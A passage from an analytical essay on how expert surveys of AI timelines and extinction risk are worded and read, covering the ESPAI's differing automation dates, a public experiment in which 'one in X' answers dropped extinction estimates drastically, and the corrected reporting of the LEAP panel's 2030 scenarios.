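Most readers see only the HLMI date. Adamczewski looked at the first 20 articles that Google Scholar listed as citing the 2024 preprint. Seven of them reported a date for HLMI or FAOL; six gave only the HLMI date, and one gave both. TIME's profile of Grace also quoted a forecast for all tasks but none for all jobs. Seven articles are a small sample, but the preference for the HLMI date is clear enough. The team did not hide the later date, which is in the preprint's abstract.

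Adamczewski argues that publishing the results separately lets people choose whichever suits their preconceptions. He would treat the questions as two versions of one question and pool the answers. Because more people answered about tasks, he drew repeatedly from the answers about occupations until both had equal weight. He then used flexible curves and the median. The results of the two approaches are:

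| Analysis | 20% chance | 50% chance | 80% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI only, original method | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| FAOL only, original method | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both pooled, Adamczewski's method | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

(His rerun of the original method puts the 50% date for FAOL at 2110 instead of the published 2116.)

The ESPAI team already merges the fixed-years and fixed-probabilities answers, which differ by a factor of two, so it cannot object in principle to pooling answers that differ because of wording. But if respondents take "every task" and "all occupations" to mean different things, the pooled date of 2073 is not a forecast of either. The date also depends on the choice to weight the two groups equally. Someone who thought the HLMI group had misread its question would give its answers less weight and get a later date.

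The width of the pooled forecast is more misleading. Its 20% and 80% points are only 55 years apart, compared with 79 for HLMI alone and 792 for FAOL alone under the original method. Combining two sets of answers that disagree so much should not make the group look more certain. It does here because Adamczewski uses the median, which produces steep curves. He rates the median's effect on the numbers as high and his confidence that it is an improvement as "very low". His confidence in pooling the questions is moderate.

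Adamczewski is most confident about a change that does not affect the dates: showing how much respondents disagree. The narrow band around the average curve in the published charts reflects only sampling error, but a casual reader could mistake it for the range of expert opinion. In his pooled data, the middle half of respondents put the chance of full automation by 2048 anywhere from 1% to 60%. He acknowledges that some of this spread comes from the different questions, and that a purist might call expert opinion on the subject undefined.

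### Whether the dates are worth anything

The harshest conclusion would be that the survey cannot provide a date. Two versions of a question about roughly the same event produced answers 69 years apart, which would mean that most respondents had no settled forecast and made one up when they saw the question, influenced by its wording. Grace and colleagues accept much of this, and list the framing effects as evidence that even the combined answers are "not an accurate guide".

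Thezvi thinks the researchers reasoned more clearly about HLMI, and that their 2047 date is late but reasonable. He would use the 2116 date for FAOL only to compare with other surveys that have similar wording. The projection from progress in respondents' own fields and the weakness of the FAOL curve after 2073 give his view some support. But the FAOL group had at least considered some hard cases before answering. Anyone who prefers 2047 because it seems more sensible is also relying on their own view of AI, so the survey adds little.

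A more modest defence is that changes between rounds are informative even if the dates are not. A bathroom scale that always reads five kilos too high gives the wrong weight but can still show whether someone has lost any. AI Impacts introduced the 2023 results this way, reporting first that the expected time to human-level performance had fallen by one to five decades since 2022.

The HLMI date moved 13 years and the FAOL date 48, hence "one to five decades", but the two waits shortened by almost the same proportion. The wait for an even chance of HLMI fell from 37 years to 24, and the wait for FAOL fell from 142 years to 93, each a drop of about 35%. The two groups still disagreed enormously about how far away the event was, but one would expect similar proportional drops if wording multiplies people's estimates by a fairly constant factor.

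The fall was also statistically significant. Grace and colleagues compared the two years' fixed-probabilities answers using Yuen's test, which leaves out the most extreme answers before comparing averages. The HLMI answers had fallen by 12.5 years (95% confidence interval 7.6 to 17.4) and the FAOL answers by 37.5 years (13 to 62). Even with the fixed-years form, which produces later dates, the wait for HLMI was 34 years in 2023, shorter than the 37 years from both forms together in 2022.

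The record before 2022 is less reassuring. Between 2016 and 2022, the HLMI date moved one year earlier and the FAOL date 26 years later. Researchers would have seemed much more pessimistic about progress to someone who followed only the FAOL question, even though their HLMI forecast had barely changed. The FAOL question had only 97 answers in 2016 and 202 in 2022, so much of the shift may be noise. A bias in the wording also cancels out between surveys only if it stays the same. "Every task" may have brought different examples to mind in October 2023, when most people had heard of ChatGPT, than in summer 2022.

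The survey is good evidence that AI researchers' expected timelines shortened sharply between 2022 and 2023, but poor evidence that automation will arrive in any particular year. Whether the 2023 timelines were more accurate depends on how AI has progressed since.

Some statements about probability also hold under both wordings. The fixed-years form and the occupation wording each lead to later dates, but respondents who were given both still put the average chance that machines would be able to do every job at 12% by 2043 and 25% by 2073. The median for 2043 was only 2%, and the average was higher because about one in six of these respondents gave 30% or more.

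## Five percent or one in fifteen million: asking for small probabilities

ESPAI respondents gave their estimates of extinction risk as percentages. An experiment on members of the public suggests that this format could greatly affect the answers. When researchers asked the same members of the public about extinction again in a different format, the median answer fell from 5% to 1 in 15 million.

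The experiment was a side project of the XPT, the 2022 tournament in which experts and superforecasters debated threats to humanity. Ezra Karger, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, helped run the tournament for the Forecasting Research Institute and wanted to compare its participants with ordinary people. He and his colleagues surveyed 912 college graduates, who were not AI researchers, recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. The graduates estimated, in percentages, the chance that humanity would go extinct by 2100, both from any cause and from AI alone.

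The follow-up survey differed in two ways. Respondents first saw ten examples of known probabilities, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), a person dying from lightning in their lifetime (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). They then filled in the X in "1-in-X" instead of giving a percentage. The table compares their answers with the tournament's medians, which the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* summarised in 2023.

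| Group | Extinction by 2100, any cause | Extinction by 2100 from AI |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 1% | 0.38% |
| Experts | 6% | 3% |
| College graduates, in percentages | 5% | 2% |
| College graduates, as "1 in X" after examples | 1 in 15 million | 1 in 30 million |

The better-known answers, 5% and 1 in 15 million, are for extinction from any cause and differ by a factor of 750,000. The answers for AI differ by a factor of 600,000 and are the closer comparison for the ESPAI. The graduates' sense of how AI compared with other dangers hardly changed between formats. Their median for AI was two fifths of their median for all causes with percentages, and half of it with the "1 in X" format. They seem to have had some idea of which risks were larger, but very little idea what probabilities to give them.

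Still, a median can fall by a factor of 750,000 without most people changing their minds that much. In a group of 100 people, for example, 45 might first answer 0% because they think the risk is negligible, while 55 answer 5%. In the follow-up, the 45 write 1 in a billion, ten of the others switch to 1 in 15 million, and 45 stay at 5%. The median has dropped from 5% to 1 in 15 million, although only ten people abandoned a substantial estimate. Karger says the public changed its beliefs a lot, so the real number of people who did so was probably much larger than ten, but the ratio of the medians cannot show how far a typical person moved.

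The cause is also unclear because the team changed the form of the answer and added the examples at the same time. Some people may also have taken a second round of questions as a hint that their first answers were wrong.

### Why neither form is neutral

On a percentage scale, every probability from 1 in 10 million to just under 1 in 100 lies between 0% and 1%. Entering 1 in 15 million means typing 0.0000067%. Few people would think to do that, and the familiar range from 0 to 100 anchors answers towards ordinary-looking numbers.

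Instructions can make small probabilities even harder to report. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), a survey of AI researchers and the public about whether AI could have experiences, told respondents what 0%, 50% and 100% mean. It defined 0% as certainty that something is not so or will never happen, and gave no example between 0% and 50%. Under that definition, a respondent who thinks an event has a one-in-a-million chance cannot honestly enter 0%, and the next whole number, 1%, is ten thousand times too high.

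People also favour round numbers such as 5, 10 and 50 over 4, 11 and 47, so an answer of 5% may stand for anything from about 3% to 7%. Such rounding is harmless for most purposes. It matters more if people use 5% to mean "small, but I don't know how small", because the answer then expresses an attitude rather than a specific probability.

In the 80,000 Hours podcast episode *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger gives the example of Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, who was asked on a New York Times podcast how likely AI was to cause human extinction. As Karger recalls it, she said that she had to be an optimist and would lean towards a lower risk, then suggested about 15%, which is high enough that an engineer would close a bridge with that chance of collapsing.

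The "1 in X" form has biases of its own. People mostly see such odds used for lotteries and freak accidents, and percentages used for elections and weather. One commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement observed that 0.1% feels like a low estimate of extinction risk and "one in a thousand" feels like a high one, though they are equal. The form is also awkward for anyone who thinks a disaster is more likely than not, because X then falls between 1 and 2. Someone who believes the chance is 70% must write something like "1 in 1.4".

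The examples probably had a strong effect too. Both of the graduates' later medians were within a factor of three of the chance of a newborn becoming president. When Karger and his colleagues removed the lowest examples from the list and asked the public sample again, several people chose the lowest number left. Karger told 80,000 Hours that such people might be badly miscalibrated, or might only mean that the risk is very low. In the second case, their answer depends on where the researchers ended the list.

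The low answers are hard to believe in any case. A typical mammal species lasts very roughly a million years, so its chance of dying out in any 78 years, the time from the tournament to 2100, is about 1 in 13,000. Humans are more numerous and adaptable than most mammals, but even a hundredth of that risk would be 1 in 1.3 million, more than ten times what the graduates gave for all causes together, including nuclear war and engineered diseases.

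Examples can still improve people's estimates. During the interview, Karger asked the host, Luisa Rodriguez, how likely an American was to die from a bee or wasp sting. She guessed less than 1 in a million. After he told her the figure for lightning, she changed her answer to 1 in 70,000. He said the true figure was around 1 in 50,000. However, stings and lightning are similar kinds of accident, and there are records of both. No list of accidents includes anything closely comparable to extinction from AI, and Karger does not know whether examples improve such forecasts on average.

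### What AI Impacts replies

In October 2025, AI Impacts responded to the suggestion that researchers who write 5% mean something far smaller. Katja Grace first argues that someone who believes the chance is 0.0001% but feels obliged to enter a whole number would choose 0% or 1%, so it is hard to see why they would write 5%.

That is a good answer if people start with a tiny number and round it, but not if they start with a vague feeling that the event is unlikely and look for a number to match. The graduates' later median was tiny, but their earlier one was 5%, not the 0% or 1% that rounding would give. AI researchers should be better with numbers than the average graduate, but this mistake could matter even if only some of them made it. In the 2023 ESPAI, about 20% of respondents gave an extremely bad outcome a probability of at least 5% but less than 10%. If two in five of those people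 meant something below 5%, the median would fall below 5%.

Grace next argues that many researchers gave much higher numbers. If an answer of 5% really means less than 1%, she asks, does 10% mean less than 2%, and what does 50% mean? She adds that it would be strange for the true distribution to have many answers above 10% and few around 5%.

The high answers are the hardest for the critics to explain. Some people say 50% when they have no idea, but having no idea is very different from believing that the chance is one in a million. In the 2023 survey, 38% of respondents gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance, and rounding up from tiny probabilities can't plausibly explain all of those answers. However, a distribution with a gap around 5% would be less strange than Grace suggests, because the forecasts for automating all occupations have a similar gap between their clusters near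 0% and 100%.

Because of these high answers, overstated small probabilities also distort the mean much less than the median. Suppose that everyone who gave an extremely bad outcome less than 10% really thought the chance was practically zero. If most of their answers were 0%, 1% or 5%, correcting them would lower the mean only from 9% to about 7.5%, while the median would drop to almost zero. Someone who multiplies the risk by the harm of a catastrophe would normally use the mean, so the problem matters less for that calculation than for the median, which newspapers quote.

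AI Impacts also compares respondents by how much thought they had given the subject. If examples of rare events made people cut their estimates by such large factors, Grace would expect those who had thought more about AI risk to have already come across some rare events and to give far lower numbers. But respondents who had thought "a lot" or "a great deal" about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines gave similar or somewhat higher numbers.

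But these people may have started thinking about the subject because they were already worried, and reading about AI gives people little practice in distinguishing 1 in 1,000 from 1 in a million. Superforecasters are a better test because they work with probabilities constantly. Their median estimate of 0.38% for extinction from AI was about an eighth of the AI experts' median, but still more than 100,000 times the graduates' 1 in 30 million. Skill with probabilities may therefore be associated with lower estimates, but the tournament provides no evidence that it leads people to estimates close to one in millions.

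Grace then points out that, as far as she knows, researchers have observed the effect only once, and that it is extreme and surprising. This is a fair reason for caution. Karger's later survey with the shortened list was a follow-up by the same team on the same public sample, so it is not an independent replication. When he spoke to 80,000 Hours, his institute had not tried the experiment on experts or superforecasters, and the dispute about the ESPAI depends on whether such groups show the effect too.

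An employee of the institute, commenting on its announcement in a personal capacity, said that the size of the effect had surprised the team. The employee expected a smaller effect among the tournament's participants, because most of the experts already had views on the topics and superforecasters are more fluent in probability. A critic agreed but replied that the gap was six orders of magnitude, so even if experts were a hundred times less affected than the public, their 3% would still become about 1 in 200,000.

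Finally, Grace writes that even if the effect is real and widespread, that would not settle whether the low answers are more reliable than the usual ones. This is her strongest reply, and the comparison with other mammals supports it. But it is only a reason not to replace the 5% with 1 in 15 million. It gives no reason to think that a percentage box measures small probabilities well.

### Three wordings in one format

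The ESPAI randomly assigns respondents to one of three questions about extinction, which provides an internal check on wording. All three concern "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", but differ in the cause and the time allowed.

| Cause named in the question | Time limit | Median in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | None | 5% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI systems | None | 10% |
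| Future AI advances | The next 100 years | 5% |

AI Impacts also counts the question about the long-run effects of HLMI, where the median for the worst outcome was 5%, and concludes that the result is "robust across question variants". The 5% did not come from the wording of any single question. But respondents answered all four questions in percentages. If people turn "small, but I don't know how small" into 5% when asked for a percentage, they will do it on all four questions, and the answers will agree.

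Question order is another reason not to treat the four questions as independent measurements. Everyone answered the question about HLMI before reaching an extinction question near the end. Someone who had recently written 5% beside "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" had that number in mind and a reason to be consistent. The HLMI question may also inflate small estimates, because respondents had to divide 100% among five outcomes. People who spread probability over a list tend to start from equal shares, here 20% each, and adjust too little.

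In the table, the median probability of extinction caused by failure to control AI is twice the median for extinction caused by AI, even though the first is one kind of the second and so cannot be more likely. As with the question about the hardest jobs to automate, naming a specific route to the outcome may have made it easier to imagine. The difference between the groups may also be smaller than the medians suggest. Just over half of those asked about control gave at least 10%, and because answers bunch at 5% and 10%, the median could have dropped to 5% if that share had been two percentage points lower.

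Rounding could also hide a real difference. The 100-year limit did not change the median, perhaps because respondents expect any AI catastrophe to come within a century, or because they ignored the limit. Or the group asked about a century may have tended to think the risk was about 5%, while the group with no time limit tended to think it was 6% or 7% but rounded down. Comparing the share of each group that gave at least 1%, 5% or 20% would distinguish these explanations better than comparing the medians.

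### Extinction, or something as bad

The phrase about disempowerment creates a separate problem, because nobody can tell how much of the 5% is for human extinction. AI Impacts added the phrase deliberately to cover every scenario that would effectively be the end of humanity, including ones with survivors. These might include a world in which only a few thousand people remain, or one in which people live comfortably but can never again make an important decision.

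The distinction between extinction and permanent loss of control matters a great deal to anyone who reports the answer as "a 5% chance of human extinction", though it may not matter much for deciding whether AI deserves serious attention. A respondent who gives 4.5% to permanent loss of control and 0.5% to extinction enters the same 5% as one who gives all 5% to extinction. AI Impacts acknowledges this among the survey's main limitations, and says there is some evidence that literal extinction makes up a small part of the total. Several respondents commented on outcomes other than extinction.

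The two halves of the phrase may also make people think of different causes. "Extinction" suggests an engineered disease or a war, while "disempowerment" suggests a gradual transfer of decisions to machines, which could happen without violence. A researcher might find one absurd and the other quite likely. The word "similarly" is meant to exclude milder outcomes, but respondents had to judge how severe a loss of power must be to resemble extinction.

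Another of Karger's projects shows how much the choice of event can matter. His institute brought together people who were concerned about AI risk and people who were sceptical of it. The two groups disagreed strongly about the danger by 2100. The institute then asked them about a broader set of bad outcomes over the next 1,000 years, including an AI-caused collapse in which at least half the population dies. The concerned group put the chance at 40% and the sceptics at 30%. Much of their apparent disagreement about whether AI is dangerous was about timing.

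### How far the tournament supports the 5%

The XPT avoided the problem of mixed outcomes. Karger says the team spent about six months on definitions, and participants could read three pages on what an AI-caused existential catastrophe meant. The 3% and 0.38% in the first table cover only extinction by 2100. The 5% in the ESPAI covers a wider range of outcomes and, in most versions, has no deadline, so it is compatible with the 3% from the tournament's AI experts.

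That agreement is weaker support than it seems. The tournament's AI experts, the ESPAI's machine learning researchers and a group of graduates recruited online all gave medians between 2% and 5% when they answered in percentages. They may all have absorbed the same reasonable view of the danger, or people may simply write low single digits when a question about an unlikely disaster comes with a percentage scale. Karger says he first reacted to the public's answers by wondering whether the team had learned anything by asking the experts.

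The superforecasters' answers, by contrast, show that not everyone asked for a percentage gives a whole number. Their median was 0.074% for extinction from nuclear war and 0.01% for extinction from engineered diseases. *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions*, an analysis of the individual forecasts, found that 13 out of 161 were no larger than about 1 in 8 trillion. Some forecasters, mostly superforecasters, entered exactly zero. The analysis leaves those zeros out of its averages, reasoning that nobody can be infinitely confident, but assumes they meant an astronomically low risk.

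The superforecasters' record does not settle who was right. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that four months of discussion, with rewards for good arguments, did not materially move either side. Participants who best predicted others' answers gave lower estimates of risk. But the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* found no correlation between people's short-run accuracy and their beliefs about existential risk. The organisers also could not pay anyone for being right about 2100, so the long-run estimates, like those in the ESPAI, were made without a direct incentive for accuracy.

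About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, and about half of the experts dropped out before the end. As with the ESPAI, who took part may have affected the answers. But the two groups' medians for AI differ by a factor of eight, which is far smaller than the change in the public's answers when they were given a new format and ten examples.

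### A test on AI researchers

A randomized experiment within the next ESPAI could settle most of this by separating the effect of the answer format from that of the examples. Half of the respondents would get a percentage box and half a "1 in X" box. Independently of the box, a third of respondents would see no examples, a third would see only fairly common events, from a coin toss to a 1 in 100 lifetime risk of dying in a car accident, and a third would see a list going down to 1 in 10 million. Each list would use percentages or odds to match the box. A commenter on the institute's announcement proposed the core of this design.

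It would also help to vary the event, asking half of the respondents about extinction alone and the rest about the usual phrase with disempowerment. That would make twelve groups of about 220 people each if as many answered as in 2023. A comparison of the two formats could still use all of the roughly 2,640 answers, and the margin of error on the difference between formats in the share giving at least 5% would be about four percentage points.

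If the format distorts answers, people given the "1 in X" box will give lower probabilities even without examples. If the examples distort answers, the list of rare events will lower probabilities in both formats, and many people will choose something close to the lowest entry. If researchers have settled beliefs, they should give roughly the same probability in all six combinations of format and examples. It would then be much harder to dismiss the 58% who gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance as careless users of percentages.

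The experiment alone would not show which format is more accurate. To find out, the team could add a few questions about rare events with known frequencies, such as deaths from stings, and see which format brings people closer to the truth. Karger told 80,000 Hours about a larger study along these lines, led by his collaborator Pavel Atanasov. Its early results, from a few hundred people, suggested that some ways of asking produce more accurate answers. A comment titled *Identify and validate better methods of eliciting low-probability forecasts* suggests leaving out people who handle small probabilities badly, or giving them less weight, and checking how the tournament's forecasts change. The team could easily run the same check here, although people who estimate sting deaths accurately may still be wrong about AI.

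An easier addition would be to show respondents each of their answers as a "1 in X" chance. Someone who entered 5% would read that this means 1 in 20, ten times the chance of 1 in 200, and could then change the answer. Those who wrote 5% for lack of a smaller number could say so.

The team could still keep its existing question. One of the twelve groups would get it unchanged, with a percentage box, no examples and the usual phrase. That group would give about 220 answers, more than each of two versions of the extinction question received in 2022, so the team could still compare the new round with the old ones.

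## The 2025 expert panel and its three scenarios

Unlike the ESPAI, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) surveys the same people about once a month. The Forecasting Research Institute, which also ran the XPT, started it in June 2025 and plans to continue for at least three years. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), published that November, gives the results of the first three rounds, or waves. One question in the first wave was about how far AI would progress by the end of 2030, and the report misdescribed the answers.

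### Who is on the panel

Murphy and colleagues wanted to survey the experts policymakers would be most likely to consult. They drew up lists of highly cited computer scientists, people who had written top-rated conference papers, leading economists, staff of major AI companies, and researchers at policy institutes. They also invited people from TIME's lists of the 100 most influential people in AI, and let invitees recommend others. Over the first three waves, 339 experts completed at least one survey: 119 in policy, 76 in computer science, 76 in industry and 68 in economics. Sixty superforecasters and 1,400 members of the American public also answered the same questions.

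The panel includes people the ESPAI mostly misses, such as economists and company staff who have not published at a machine learning conference. Twenty of the industry members worked for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia.

Each LEAP wave has five or six questions and takes experts a median of 44 minutes, nearly three times as long as the 2023 ESPAI. Experts who complete every wave earn $2,000 a year, and the institute gives prizes for accurate forecasts and well-argued explanations.

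Few people accept such a commitment, and only 280 of the 4,013 people on the full lists (7%) completed a survey. People with ties to effective altruism made up 14% of those invited but 28% of respondents, a selection ratio of about 2.4. That is higher than Paul Christiano thought plausible for opinions about AI risk in the ESPAI. Some of the excess may come from people the institute added to its lists later, and it defined "ties" broadly enough to cover anyone working on AI safety. When Murphy and colleagues reduced these respondents' share to 12% by weighting, the overall results barely changed. This is reassuring about forecasts of AI progress, but the first three waves didn't ask about extinction, on which the movement's members might differ more from other experts.

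### Three futures for 2030

The disputed question described three scenarios in about two pages. The table shows some of what AI can do in each by the end of 2030.

| | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | Reviews literature like a capable PhD student, but rarely solves hard problems in new ways | Automated labs with human assistants make rapid but not revolutionary advances | Does years of research in days, weeks or months |
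| Software | Handles about half of freelance jobs that take an experienced person 8 hours | Handles almost all freelance jobs of up to 5 days | No human freelancer does better |
| Writing | Respectable short stories | Novels that publishers could release after normal editing | Novels good enough for a Pulitzer Prize |
| Household robots | Make coffee and handle a dishwasher in some homes, slowly and with occasional help | Do the same in any American home, as fast as most people and without help | Do the same in any home in the world, faster than most people, and fix the plumbing |

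Respondents were to consider what AI could do, regardless of whether anyone used it. A capability counted only if AI could do the task about as reliably as a human professional and for no more than that person's salary. The question had no "none of these" option and no option for progress slower than the "slow" scenario.

Respondents then predicted what percentage of LEAP panelists would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as "best matching the general level of AI progress". The institute plans to ask the panel, or a similar one, to make that choice in December 2030. On average, the experts predicted that 28% would choose "slow" and 23% "rapid", which leaves 49% for "moderate".

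The original report instead stated that the average expert saw "a 23% chance" that the world would most closely resemble the rapid scenario. Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* likewise presented the result as the odds experts gave to the technology leaders' timeline.

### A predicted vote is not a probability

Yarrow Bouchard, who says she is no expert on survey design, criticised this in a 2025 Effective Altruism Forum post, *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*. She gives the example of two people who both expect 30% of panelists to choose "slow", one 51% sure of this and the other 99% sure. The question asks only for the percentage of panelists, so both answer 30, and the survey doesn't record how sure they are. Similarly, a forecast that a candidate will get 55% of the vote does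 not mean that the candidate has a 55% chance of winning.

A little algebra shows what would be needed to get from one number to the other. Let *p* be a respondent's probability that progress will really be rapid. Let *a* be the share of the panel she expects to choose "rapid" if it is, and *b* the share she expects to choose it if it is not. The average vote share she should expect is

*p* × *a* + (1 − *p*) × *b*.

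Suppose a respondent gives rapid progress a 10% chance, and expects 90% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 15% if it does not. She should predict a vote share of about 23%. So should a respondent who gives rapid progress a 40% chance but expects a cautious panel, with 50% choosing "rapid" if it happens and 5% if it does not. The vote share a respondent predicts equals her probability of rapid progress only by coincidence or if she expects the panel to be unanimous and correct. The survey did not ask how respondents expected the panel to vote in each case, so nobody can work out their probabilities from their answers.

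Even this assumes that respondents averaged over the possible outcomes. Bouchard compares the question to asking what percentage of volcanologists in 2050 will say that a particular volcano has erupted. Nearly all the volcanologists will agree, so someone who thinks an eruption is 49% likely might answer 0%, and someone who thinks 51% might answer 100%. Most LEAP experts cannot have reasoned that way about rapid progress, because the middle half of their answers ran from 10% to 30%. They may have expected a divided panel or given their own probability of rapid progress.

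That second reading was easy to make because the question about other people's votes was followed by an instruction to select the scenario that "best represents your views". One of the panel's forecasters, an institute employee who had not worked on the survey, admitted on the forum to misreading the question as how likely each scenario was to get the most votes. For the respondent above who gives rapid progress a 10% chance, that reading would give an answer of about 10%, not 23%. The published average probably mixes several readings, in unknown proportions.

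Anyone who did try to forecast the vote also had misleading information about the voters. The question described the panel as 40% computer scientists and 10% economists, but it was 22% and 20% according to Murphy and colleagues' final counts. This probably mattered little, since the different kinds of experts gave similar forecasts.

### The institute's replies and the correction

Connacher Murphy replied to Bouchard on the forum, speaking for himself, not for the institute. He quickly agreed that the report should have kept the words "best matching" when describing the results. At first he defended presenting the results as probabilities, because the question relied on "intersubjective resolution", in which a group's later judgement decides which forecasts were right.

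There is a good case for such questions. No official statistic will show in 2030 whether AI progress was moderate or rapid, so the institute needs another way to score the forecasts. Murphy argued that using the panel's later verdict lets the institute reward people for accuracy. The ESPAI cannot do this, and its respondents lose nothing by giving careless answers.

But the panel's later verdict is also an opinion, and panelists already disagreed in 2025 about what existing systems could do. Murphy said some people thought the slow scenario had already happened, while another commenter found that view "crazy". If people cannot agree on what current systems can do, many may also vote for the wrong scenario in 2030, and anyone forecasting the vote has to allow for that.

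A vote share is still not a probability, and the institute eventually accepted this. By 2 December 2025 it had corrected its forum post and changed the report to state that the average expert thinks "23% of LEAP panelists will say" progress was rapid. Bouchard gives much of the credit to another forum user, titotal, who argued the point with the institute. Wladawsky-Berger (2025), a blogger, used the new wording in his summary of the report that month.

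The correction made the report accurate, but the answers are still ambiguous because nobody can tell which question each respondent had in mind. This affects only a small part of LEAP. Most of its questions are about things like the share of American electricity that AI will use, which people can forecast without guessing how others will vote.

### Whether "slow" was slow enough

Bouchard originally objected to the scenarios themselves. She thought the slow scenario described AI that was close to, or had even reached, artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can. If so, offering it as the lowest option could anchor respondents by suggesting that they should expect at least a great deal of progress. She would have preferred a lowest scenario in which AI stagnates or improves only modestly.

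Murphy replied that "best matching" covers outcomes below the slow scenario, and that the panelists could understand this. He argued that more scenarios would have made the survey longer and the answers less careful. His team had tried versions with a section on current capabilities, but considered the extra burden too great. He added that LEAP has other questions for people who expect very little from AI.

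The "best matching" wording gives everyone an option, since even someone who expects no progress can predict that the panel will choose "slow". But it does not prevent anchoring, because respondents can understand the instruction and still be influenced by the choices. It also puts very different expectations under one answer. A prediction that 28% will choose "slow" could mean that respondents expect AI to stall, or that they expect it to write good literature reviews and do half of the day-long jobs of freelance programmers.

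Benjamin Tereick, who disclosed that he had recommended a major grant to the institute, argued that the answers made a large bias unlikely. He reasoned that if respondents had found the slow scenario wildly ambitious, they would have given it more than 28%. Bouchard replied that the survey's defenders could just as easily have cited a much higher figure as proof that respondents had not been swayed by the framing. She compared Tereick's reasoning to judging a drug without a control group. She is right that answers to one version of a question cannot show how people would have answered another, but they also cannot establish that the scenarios biased anyone.

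Tereick had better evidence in LEAP's other questions. A question in the first wave let experts forecast that AI would have very little effect by 2040, and on average they gave a 16% chance that it would matter no more than a "technology of the year", such as the video recorder. Such moderate answers, on a scale that included much lower levels of impact, are hard to reconcile with an extreme anchoring effect from the three scenarios. The comparison is loose, though, because the two questions have different dates and this one concerns AI's effects rather than its abilities.

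The institute could measure the bias by showing half of the experts the three original scenarios and the other half those three plus a fourth, in which AI stays at its current level. If the second group gave the two lowest scenarios together about the same share as the first group gave "slow" alone, the missing option would not have mattered. With 150 experts in each group, and answers as spread out as those for "rapid" in 2025, the margin of error on the difference would be between three and four percentage points.

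### The slow scenario in late 2026

Whether the slow scenario seems too ambitious depends on one's view of what AI can do, and Bouchard's was unusually sceptical. She put the chance of AGI before the end of 2032 at well under 1 in 1,000. A year later, with four years left until the scenario's deadline, some of its items look much less ambitious.

AI has progressed fastest in software. In May 2026 the evaluation group METR estimated that a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model had an 80% success rate on software tasks that take a human expert about three hours. The scenario requires success on only about half of the 8-hour jobs, and a model that succeeds 80% of the time on three-hour tasks will succeed half the time on longer ones. By December the strongest models often finished tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. AI has roughly reached this part of the scenario, although success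 on well-specified tasks is not quite the same as success in freelance work, which includes vague requests and clients who change their minds.

In at least one field, mathematics, AI has gone beyond the slow scenario, which describes research breakthroughs as almost entirely the work of human-run labs. Bouchard had listed the ability to produce "novel and feasible solutions to difficult problems", even if only rarely, among the signs that the scenario was close to AGI. AI has since solved mathematical problems that had been open for decades. The scenario's description may still fit sciences that depend on physical experiments, where the moderate scenario includes automated laboratories.

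Bouchard's objection is strongest for household robots. She pointed out that users of the forecasting site Metaculus, who tend to expect fast AI progress, did not predict robots that can do various chores until mid-2032, after the scenario's deadline. But the Metaculus question is about a reliable, general household robot, while the scenario's robot is slow and sometimes needs help. Robotics companies have published videos of machines loading dishwashers, but the videos don't show how often the machines fail or what they cost to run. The scenario is also unclear about how good the robot must be, because it allows for human guidance while the general instructions require professional reliability.

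These developments weaken the claim that the slow scenario was an unreasonable minimum for 2030. The scenario may still have anchored the answers, depending on what respondents would have written in 2025 if they had seen a lower option. If it raised their expectations of AI in software and mathematics, it moved them towards what has since happened.

### What changed in 2026

Murphy told Bouchard that LEAP was running its own tests of framing and would share more about them. The institute does not appear to have published the results by early December 2026, but later surveys have dealt with some of the problems in other ways.

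Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, used similar scenarios in a separate survey between October 2025 and February 2026. They treated each person's answers as the probabilities that a panel of experts would judge each scenario the best match. This avoids confusing a vote share with a probability, though the lowest scenario is still the same. On average, economists gave 39% to slow progress, 47% to moderate and 14% to rapid.

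LEAP included a shorter version of that survey in February 2026, and an appendix to the paper compares the two. The median LEAP economist gave 25% to slow progress and 20% to rapid progress, compared with 40% and 10% in the separate survey. The paper suggests differences in who took part and when as possible reasons. If LEAP kept its vote-share wording, the wording could be another reason, because people who expect a divided panel will give less extreme answers than people who state their own probabilities.

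The eighth wave, in April and May 2026, included a clearer question about AGI. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), panelists estimated the probability that more than half of the panel would agree, before 2100, that AGI exists, so their answers distinguish 51% confidence from 99%. The median expert answer was 80%. The answers are still forecasts of the panel's opinion, so a respondent who expects AGI but expects colleagues to deny it should give a lower number.

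The institute's summaries of its results are still disputed. In *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026), Good Judgment complained that a blog post about the fifth wave left out the nuance of the full report. Good Judgment is a company built around superforecasters, and the blog post was about when AI would beat them, so the company has an interest in the answer.

In the eighth wave, the institute repeated its question about AI's impact by 2040, which uses a scale from 5 ("technology of the month") to 10 (an event that alters the fate of the planet). Among people who answered both times, the average rose over nine months from 7.86 to 8.06 for experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 for superforecasters. Because these averages compare the same people, changes in who answered cannot explain the increases, whereas they could explain changes in the ESPAI's results between 2022 and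 2023. The shift was far from universal, with 15% of people across the two groups raising their forecast by more than one point and 11% lowering it by more than one point.

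## The forecasts compared with what AI has since done

Even a representative survey can produce wrong forecasts. It is too early to check the 2023 ESPAI's forecast for HLMI, but respondents also estimated when AI would be able to do 39 narrower tasks, and AI has since done several of them.

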